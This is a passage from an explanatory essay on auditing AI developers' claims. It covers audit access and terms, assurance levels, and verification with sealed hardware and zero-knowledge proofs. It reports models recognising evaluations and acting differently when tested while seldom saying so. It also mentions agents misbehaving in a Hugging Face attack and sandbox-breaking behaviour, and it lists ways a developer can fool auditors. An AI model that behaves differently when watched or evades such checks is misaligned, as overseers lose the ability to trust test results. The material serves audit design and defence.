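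Anthropic's approach makes it easier for an employee to mention something nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's gives more protection against leaks, but an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to know that she contacted an assessor. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. Another of the four, the research lab Transluce, can take disputes about its access to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

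### When procedures become paperwork

Critics of registers and reviews argue, with good examples, that companies fill in the forms and carry on as before. Gomez and colleagues describe the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident-response procedures before its 2017 data breach but had failed to repair known weaknesses, which attackers used. At Boeing, auditors of the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

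California makes a similar accusation against OpenAI in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI had a written framework for managing risk, which allowed for assessments both before and after a model's release. The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI can't refute it with written commitments alone.

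The Boeing case also supports the other side, because auditors discovered the gap by examining what people did as well as what the manuals required. So does the Hugging Face attack, where METR and Redwood worked from internal records and their report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Both cases are decent evidence that people who examine operations find problems, but weaker evidence that a company with a claims procedure makes fewer false claims. Showing that would require comparing companies with and without such a procedure. Gomez and colleagues analyse designs and don't make that comparison.

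A company can at least check whether its own review procedure catches bad claims. If the airline's reviewers have approved 60 claims out of 60, the rule of three puts their underlying refusal rate below 5 per cent. Chaudhury found that outsiders could directly verify only about a fifth of the published claims in his audit, so reviewers who never send anything back are probably not reading closely. The internal auditor can test them by submitting a claim with a deliberate flaw, such as an error rate measured on baggage questions but advertised for refunds. Only the auditor and the chief executive know about the test, and if the reviewers approve the claim, the auditor stops it before it reaches the website.

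## Choosing the access and depth of an outside audit

Internal auditors report to the board, so customers rarely see the findings. A customer who doubts a developer's claim usually wants an outside auditor, and what that auditor can conclude depends heavily on terms agreed before the work starts. Most of these terms are still set in private contracts negotiated case by case.

Suppose a bank is considering an AI agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The developer claims that the agent oversteps its permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The bank wants an outside audit of that claim before it connects the agent to its accounts.

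### The terms of an audit

The scope should cover the agent as the bank will run it, with its tools, filters and permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps. They would also let auditors widen the scope during the work, because some problems appear only then. A good final report lists what the auditors left out and why. If the report names only the model, the bank has to notice for itself that nobody tested the payment tools.

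The auditor also needs a standard to judge the agent against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but no generally accepted criteria for the most capable AI systems are detailed enough to use. The bank already has a threshold, 1 in 1,000 tasks, and can ask the auditor to define "overstepping" before the first test. Without a standard, the report is likely to end in a phrase such as "no significant concerns", which hardly any result could contradict. Judging the developer against its own policy is a little better, but a developer with a lax policy will pass.

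Queries alone give too little access for this claim, because the bank's invoices will differ from those the auditor uses. The auditor should also see logs of the agent's work for existing customers and talk to the engineers who handle incidents. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. If the important findings in a report begin with "the company told us", the auditor had poor access. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

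Security terms have to protect both sides. The developer may want auditors to read its most sensitive files on its own premises, or to show some files to only some of the auditors. The auditors need a promise that the developer won't watch the tests or keep the questions. Readers can spot a careless arrangement in the description of the methods, for example if the developer's staff ran the tests or the auditors sent secret questions through an ordinary customer account.

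Outside evaluators' right to publish varies widely, even within one company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish, while those in the middle tier don't. Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

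METR had weaker terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and to other non-public information. They had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information, and METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw silently until it had approved the information METR would publish. If a report has no statement about redactions and withdrawals, readers can't tell whether problems are absent because none were found or because a company kept them out.

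The developer should see a draft, because auditors make mistakes. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements. Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's objections and the auditors' answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. If a report doesn't mention the company's comments, readers can't tell whether the auditors corrected a date or softened a conclusion in response.

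Finally, the report needs a validity period. It should name the version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, along with the changes that would end the auditor's assurance. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to end that assurance. If the report gives only a publication date, the bank can't tell whether it covers the version on sale.

### Four levels of assurance

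Even with good terms, a three-week audit supports different conclusions from a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor checked rather than took on trust.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | What they may conclude | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, through queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | They found no evidence of a given dangerous ability in three weeks of testing | Typically a few weeks |
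| 2: moderate | One or more systems in more depth; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | They reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release rules for this system | Months, at least |
| 3: high | Any system, process or decision, with full access to the models' internals and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Several years |
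| 4: very high | All of this, plus the hardware, the buildings and the verification tools themselves | The supply chain for chips, and the cryptographic tools | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Continuous |

A first-level auditor can discover that a system writes working attack code, or that a safety filter fails at its basic task. The auditor can't expect to find abilities that take skill to draw out, or anything the company deliberately hides. A clean result is also weak evidence about the rest of the company. For the bank, this level would produce little more than an error rate on the auditor's own invoices.

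At the second level, auditors rely on direct evidence rather than the company's statements. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that customers get the same system the auditors examined. They read release checklists and decision records, then interview staff to learn whether people follow the written rules. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it could still miss a competent fraud. The bank would learn whether the developer's logs match its claim, which is probably all the bank needs.

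The third level should catch most concealment, because the auditors may look anywhere and watch major decisions as the company makes them. At the fourth level, auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues have treaties in mind for this level, such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

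In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems), with the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They called the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. The third would require software that automatically detects changes in a model's behaviour, computing records reliable enough to rule out a hidden training run, accreditation for auditors, and a body to oversee them. The fourth would require hardware that can attest to what it ran, logs that reveal tampering, and ways to test the chips themselves. They thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

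Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if companies followed the paper's advice. By contrast, Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that he plans some pilot audits but doesn't want his institute, AVERI, to become an auditor.

### Has anyone done a second-level audit?

Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be achievable by mid-2026. The closest example so far is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave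 it free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The length of the work and the kinds of evidence fit the second level. The subject fits less well, because METR mainly studied how fast the models were improving, while a second-level audit should establish whether the company's safeguards and decisions match its claims.

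In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR could disagree with Anthropic in public.

However, readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

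More audits of this depth may follow. The METR team embedded at Anthropic started in October, and OpenAI signed its four assessors in November. Such an audit takes months, so there was not enough time to complete one by early December.

### Objections to deeper audits

Deeper audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more. A small developer can't pay that for every release, so they propose reserving the higher levels for greater risks. Customers can also split the cost of an audit. If 50 banks used the same agent, a $1 million audit would cost each bank $20,000, although each would still have to check that the auditor had tested settings like its own.

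Companies also have secrets to protect. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An oversight body that read the unredacted report could judge whether a redaction was fair and whether the auditors had reasoned well. That wouldn't satisfy Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She has a point, because other researchers can't improve a method they can't see.

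There may also be too few auditors. The embedded team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Chiodo would want an audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from other firms, which spreads the work but doesn't create more experts. The shortage is a strong objection to verdicts on a whole company, but it matters much less for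 the bank's claim, which a few people could test in a few months.

The most serious objection is that audits may reassure people who should still be worried. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a pledge that a brief first-level audit could satisfy. Embedded auditors may also be too lenient with a company after befriending its staff, which Edwards calls a recipe for cultural capture. Putting the assurance level on the front page of the report would help only readers who know the scale. A customer who remembers only "independently audited" could be worse off than one who knows that nobody has checked.

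### How a developer can pass without deserving to

The simplest way to cheat an audit is to give the auditor a better-behaved system than customers get. But auditors sometimes need a special version, such as one without filters, to see what could happen if the filters failed. The report should therefore name every version tested, and the auditor should compare at least one of them with the version on sale.

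A developer can also change some of the answers an auditor receives without changing the system. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and an auditor submits 500 applications from each group through a connection that the lender controls. Unaltered answers would show 300 approvals for men and 200 for women, a ratio of 0.67. If the lender turns 40 of the women's refusals into approvals, altering only 4 per cent of all the answers, the ratio rises to 240 ÷ 300, or 0.80, and the model appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

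The auditor can catch this by resubmitting some of the applications through channels the lender doesn't associate with the audit, such as ordinary brokers' accounts. One in six of the women's approvals is false, so rechecking 17 of them chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false approval. This works only if the model gives the same answer to the same application each time. If it doesn't, the auditor has to compare approval rates, which requires many more applications.

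A developer who chooses the test may be able to pass an audit without tampering with anything. In the stereotype experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues, the result depended on the kind of prompt, so a developer could have offered only the personnel memos for audit and passed with accurate figures. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define the metrics and success criteria themselves.

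Explanations can also hide an unfair rule. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants with low incomes, and also refuses many older applicants whatever they earn. When the auditor asks how the model decides, the lender fits a simple rule to its past decisions, "refuse anyone who earns less than £25,000", that reproduces 900 of 1,000 decisions. The rule doesn't mention age, but 90 of the 100 exceptions might be older people whom the model refused even though they earned £25,000 or more. The auditor should ask for the exceptions, sorted by age group. A more direct test is to resubmit applications with only the age changed and see whether the decisions change.

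### Models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently under audit without anyone at the company intending it. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation.

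A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. If it considered this just as often in real use, the test might still be representative. Research at OpenAI suggests that models do so much less often in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether they respect warnings with their reasoning in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

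Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success seems to have depended on how they interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the latter case, they may have treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

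*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments with the opposite result, in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. So an auditor can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured error rate, because that rate may be too high or too low, depending on the behaviour and the test.

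For the bank, this could greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose an auditor gives the agent 1,000 invented tasks and it never oversteps its permissions. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent. But if the agent considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those tasks, only the other 40 resemble its ordinary work in this respect, and 40 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 7 per cent. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, since many models will behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, but the auditor can't tell where from these results.

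Even the 40 may include cases where the model suspected a test, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent.

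Anthropic tries to get around this by reading the model's internals. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For three earlier Claude models, the share was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness of the test made those choices better or worse, which readers need to know to adjust the results. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it concedes that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

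Some claims are affected less than others. A demonstrated ability still counts, whatever the model believed at the time. Comparisons between models may also hold up fairly well. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. "The new version oversteps less often than the old one" is therefore a safer claim than "it oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks".

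More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with another model imitating the responses of the tools they use, but an inconsistent response can reveal that the conversation is a test. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor who has the resources should run realistic tests and also sample real use.

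Unlike most auditors, the bank has real invoices to test with. It could let the agent prepare payments for a few months while ordinary software blocks any action outside the agent's permissions and records each attempt. Because the work would be real, the agent would be less likely to detect a test. If the software recorded no such attempts in 3,000 tasks, the bank would have good evidence for the developer's claim, at least for that version of the agent and the bank's own invoices.

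## Checking a claim without revealing the model or the data

An auditor sometimes needs the model file, but the developer won't hand it over because anyone who copies the file has the product. The auditor may also be unwilling to share the test questions, which lose their value once they reach the training data. Most audits handle this with a confidentiality agreement, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor about the result. Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can produce a result that outsiders can check without seeing the model.

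Suppose a company claims that its language model correctly answers at least 90 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about drug doses. A pharmacists' association wrote the questions and keeps them secret, and the company keeps the model's weights secret. A hospital wants to know the score and has no particular reason to trust either the company or the association.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

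A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory that the area uses, so that the machine's owner can't read or alter the work going on inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to run benchmarks in such an area. The dosing test would go like this:

1. The sealed area starts from a program that anyone can inspect. The company and the association confirm that the right program is running, and each uploads its files in encrypted form. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
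2. The program computes a hash of the model, one of the questions and one of the code that marks the answers.
3. The marking code puts the questions to the model inside an isolated compartment, and only the total score comes out.
4. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the hashes to the score. It uses a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The statement goes into a public log.
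5. The hospital checks the signature.

A valid signature alone is not enough. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hash of the program must match an approved version, and the statement must include a random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement. The company and the association need that last check before they upload anything.

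The hospital also sees only the hash of the marking code. If the code printed "92 per cent" regardless of the model's answers, the attestation would still be genuine. Somebody the hospital trusts, such as a regulator, has to read the code and the questions and confirm that their hashes match those in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's sealed hardware and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The prototype handled 1.84 tokens (word pieces) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). If each dosing question takes 200 tokens, the sealed test would run for 30 hours and cost $11.60, far less than an auditor's fee. Sealing about doubled the cost. The rest of the increase came from running the model on a general-purpose processor,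 because Amazon's sealed areas couldn't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs with a sealed mode, such as Nvidia's H100.

Memory was a more awkward limit. The model had to be compressed to fit in the sealed area, and the compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The sealed area can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one. But that statement doesn't show that the two perform equally well, and a gap of 7.5 points would matter to a hospital. Datasets can also be too large for sealed memory, a problem that *PAL*M* (2026) addresses for large generative models.

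### Proving the same score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without showing the secret numbers in it. It needs no special hardware. For the dosing test, the company would take four steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to the model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on the questions and keeps every intermediate value.
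3. Its software writes the calculation as a long list of equations and produces a proof that the values satisfy them all and that the weights match the commitment.
4. The hospital runs a short program that checks the proof.

Unlike an ordinary hash, a commitment of this kind lets the company later prove facts about the committed numbers, such as the result of a calculation on them, without revealing the numbers.

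Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of long sums. Many proof systems check these with a method called sumcheck, which can catch one false step among billions in a short check. For example, a dishonest company might claim that four committed numbers, with 3 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row, add up to 15, when the true total is 14. The checker asks for a straight line whose heights at 0 and 1 are the totals of the top and bottom rows. The true line is 8 − 2x, but its heights are 8 and 6, which add up to 14, so the company can't send it. It sends a false line instead, such as 8 − x, whose heights of 8 and 7 add up to 15.

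The checker picks a number at random, say 10. The false line has a height of −2 at 10, so the company must defend −2 as the total of a new row, which is −9 times the top row plus 10 times the bottom row. (For any choice x, the weights are 1 − x and x.) The new row is −7 and −5, which add up to −12. The company is still defending a false total, but the sum is half as long. After one more round a single number is left, and the company can't show that its false value matches the commitment.

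A cheater goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick the point where the true and false lines cross, and two different lines cross at most once. In real systems, the checker can pick from as many as about 2<sup>256</sup> numbers, so this is extremely unlikely. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions that aren't sums, the company proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

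In practice, the company's software derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so nobody has to ask for them and anyone can check the finished proof years later. Random masks on the values keep the checker from learning anything about the weights.

### What each method takes on trust

With sealed hardware, the hospital has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer, which could in principle sign a false statement. A proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer, but Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that it shifts trust elsewhere. The hospital still has to trust the cryptography and the software that applies it. Some proof systems begin with a ceremony that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Some also depend on the difficulty of mathematical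 problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

Mistakes in the software are the more immediate worry. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that a public version of one prover, zkLLM, didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim. The proof still passed when they changed only the weights. Somebody has to audit the prover before anyone can put much trust in its proofs.

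Sealed hardware also hides the association's questions from the company. In the usual kind of proof, the company has to see the questions because it runs the model itself, so the association would need new ones for the next test.

### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues collected the published costs of such systems and measured six provers themselves. They trace the slowness mainly to three things.

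Proofs use finite-field arithmetic, which works on whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, much as hours wrap round at 12. It is exact, whereas AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, and multiplying two of them by long multiplication takes 64 smaller multiplications on hardware that multiplies 32 bits at a time.

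A prover also has to account for all the intermediate values, which a model normally discards as it runs. To prove one fine-tuning step (a small adjustment to a trained model) for a model with 7 billion weights, one prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes in total, about 200 times the size of the weights in their usual 16-bit form. The proof fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processed the layers one at a time.

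The prover must also commit to all this data. Committing to 268 million numbers and proving the result took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor. A company can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment, but it must commit to new intermediate values for each new input. In Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time spent on proofs about the fixed weights stayed near 11.5 seconds, while the time for the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

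zkLLM reports that proving one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens takes 803 seconds. A pass is one reading of the input, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Proving a test of 10,000 such passes would take about 93 days on one GPU, or one day on 93 GPUs, because the passes are independent. At $2 an hour for each GPU, either option would cost about $4,500. An audit can afford that, but a service that answers millions of questions a day can't afford to prove every answer.

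The real figure may be higher. When Xia and colleagues ran the public version of zkLLM on a slightly different GPU, their timings worked out to 25.5 minutes per pass for a model with only 7 billion weights. At that speed, 10,000 passes would take almost six months.

Proving fine-tuning is even slower, relative to the fine-tuning itself. The VeriLoRA paper reports that proving each step took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 5,000 to 11,000 times. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, though some fine-tuning proofs took up to 47 seconds to check.

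### From tiny models to large ones

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of proved test results for arbitrary kinds of model. Their tool converts a model into equations, proves that the model produced each answer, and bundles the proofs with the hash of the weights. It worked on models ranging from simple regressions to nanoGPT, a toy language model. Although nanoGPT had only 250,000 weights, proving each token it produced took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. zkLLM, published the same year, proves one pass through a model 52,000 times larger in less time, largely because its developers designed it for language models and GPUs.

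Proofs are already practical for the small models behind many ordinary products. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system for organising audits that use such proofs. In their example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model and approved input data. For a credit model with 7,800 weights, generating a proof took 0.74 seconds on an Apple desktop-class processor, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Generating the proof took about 100,000 times as long as making the prediction, which takes only 7 millionths of a second. At that rate, a lender could prove 10,000 predictions in about two hours.

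Their results for larger models need confirmation. They report a time of about 7.8 seconds for image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, and say it stays constant because the software pads every calculation to the same size. But the largest of these models does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and South and colleagues, using an earlier version of the same toolkit, found that the resources required rose in line with the number of operations.

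In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the order of events so that the developer can't tune the model to the test. The auditor first fixes the metric and an acceptable range, then the developer commits to the model, and finally the auditor chooses the test texts. The metric might be how well the model predicts a text, or the gap in that figure between texts about two groups of people.

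The name stands for "proof of training", but the system doesn't prove how the developer trained the model, and leaving that out keeps the computing time practical. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system that did prove the training needed about 15 minutes for each step on an image model with 10 million weights. Their system takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for a 512-token text with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second. However, they timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the results, so a complete audit of a real model could take longer.

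The fastest system on Xia and colleagues' list comes from Attestable, a start-up in Tel Aviv. According to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*, several of its founders came from the blockchain company Starkware and are bringing zero-knowledge proofs from that industry to AI. Attestable reports 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. At that rate, the 10,000 passes would take four and a half days, compared with 93 days for zkLLM.

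noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* sets out the conditions behind the figure. The system accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can normally take, and rounds some of the arithmetic to 8-bit integers. In August 2026 Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that outsiders could run. The hospital would want both before relying on its proofs, because speed is no use if a cheat can forge them.

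This table estimates how long a test of 1,000 cases would take on one machine at each reported speed. The estimates are rough because the speeds were measured on different machines and with inputs of different lengths.

| Prover | Model | Length of each case | Time to prove 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | Credit model, 7,800 weights | 24 inputs | 12 minutes |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | One token of output | 32 days |
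| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 9 days |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 36 hours |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 11 hours |

### How sealed hardware fails

Sealed hardware is much faster than any of these provers, but researchers keep finding flaws in it. Attackers can infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as its timing. They can also interfere with the processor while it runs, or make it use the wrong memory locations. A serious flaw can expose the model and the questions, and let an attacker produce a false score with a genuine signature.

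Manufacturers exclude some attacks from their guarantees. For example, noze notes that Nvidia's document on the H100's sealed mode leaves out "sophisticated physical attacks". The company under test may own the machine, and would then have both a motive to tamper with it and the physical access to do so. The test should therefore run in a data centre owned by someone with no stake in the score. A test of one of Amazon's own models on Amazon's sealed hardware would convince few sceptics for the same reason.

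An attestation includes the version of the low-level software on the chip, so a checker can reject versions with known flaws. However, a flaw discovered in 2027 may cast doubt on a score from 2026. The two sides can reduce this risk by running the test on hardware from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. A forger would then have to defeat every machine. But each extra machine holds a copy of the secrets, and breaking any one of the machines is enough to leak them.

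Another option, proposed in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), is to back up the H100's sealed mode with zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen answers. In simulations, this kept 99 per cent of normal throughput and added 7 cents to the cost of a query. That extra cost is easier to justify for a question about dosing than for casual chat.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof doesn't make up for an unsuitable test, such as the one behind Workado's figure. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the dosing test, all the questions might be about adults, or the wrong answers might include tenfold overdoses, which count the same as trivial slips in a simple percentage.

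Secrecy can make such problems harder to find. If the company publishes each answer with a proof, outsiders can calculate other metrics, such as the error rate for children's doses, but a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model. If the company publishes only a proved total, the answers stay private, but outsiders can't see any weakness that the total hides. The association should therefore choose several metrics in advance, including the number of dangerous overdoses, and have the company prove them all.

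The proof may also apply to a slightly different model, because most provers first round the weights to whole numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues estimate that this causes an error of up to one part in 1,000, and want auditors to confirm that the error is small enough for the claim being checked.

A proof also doesn't show that the company ran a large model, even if the committed file is large. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider picks weights that make most of the calculation pointless, so a much smaller model could do the same work, yet the proof still passes. If the test was good, this doesn't harm a hospital that cares only about the dosing score, but a customer who pays extra for a bigger model has been cheated.

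### Is the model in service the one that passed?

The company could commit to its best model, prove that model's score and then serve customers one that is cheaper to run. *NANOZK* notes that a provider can substitute a smaller model, compress the weights heavily or send back stored answers, and users can't tell. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and compare it with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests.

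Serving customers from sealed hardware narrows the gap most directly. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the sealed area looks up the tested model's hash in the public log and won't start if the model loaded into it doesn't match. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its test score, the question and the answer. The hospital's software can check this statement automatically. The hashes should also cover the standing instructions. Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications does this and also records the application, so an applicant who appeals can have an auditor confirm which model, instructions and text produced the score.

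South and colleagues propose instead that the company answer at normal speed and prove an answer only when the customer challenges it. The customer can later pick an answer and demand a proof that the committed model produced it. If the company uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, challenging 300 answers at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one that came from the cheaper model. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs, each covering a single pass through the model, take just under three days on one GPU.

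Challenges work only if the company can't predict them or later change its account of what the model answered. The company must therefore either give customers signed copies of their answers or publish a running hash of all questions and answers. It also has to save the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Otherwise, it could explain away a mismatch as chance.

Statistical checks need less computing but give weaker evidence. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another provider can later compare them with its own run, using a fraction of the original computing time, to check whether anyone changed the model or the prompt. That provider needs a copy of the model, so the method suits openly available models better than secret ones.

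*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check that adds a few extra tokens to a calculation already running under a privacy method, such as multi-party computation, in which several organisations compute together on data that none of them can read. The check adds little computation, but the privacy method adds much more. The approach makes sense for a hospital that already needs the privacy method to protect patients' notes and can accept the delay.

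### Choosing a method

Sealed hardware is the best fit for the dosing claim because the model is large, the questions must stay secret, and the hospital wants to know which model it is getting every day, not just on the day of the test. Proofs would be better for the bank's small credit model, since they cost the bank almost nothing and an auditor can check them years later. Neither method helps with a claim about how the company makes its decisions, because no program can test that.

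| Method | Who sees the secrets | What a reader has to trust | Cost | Best suited to |
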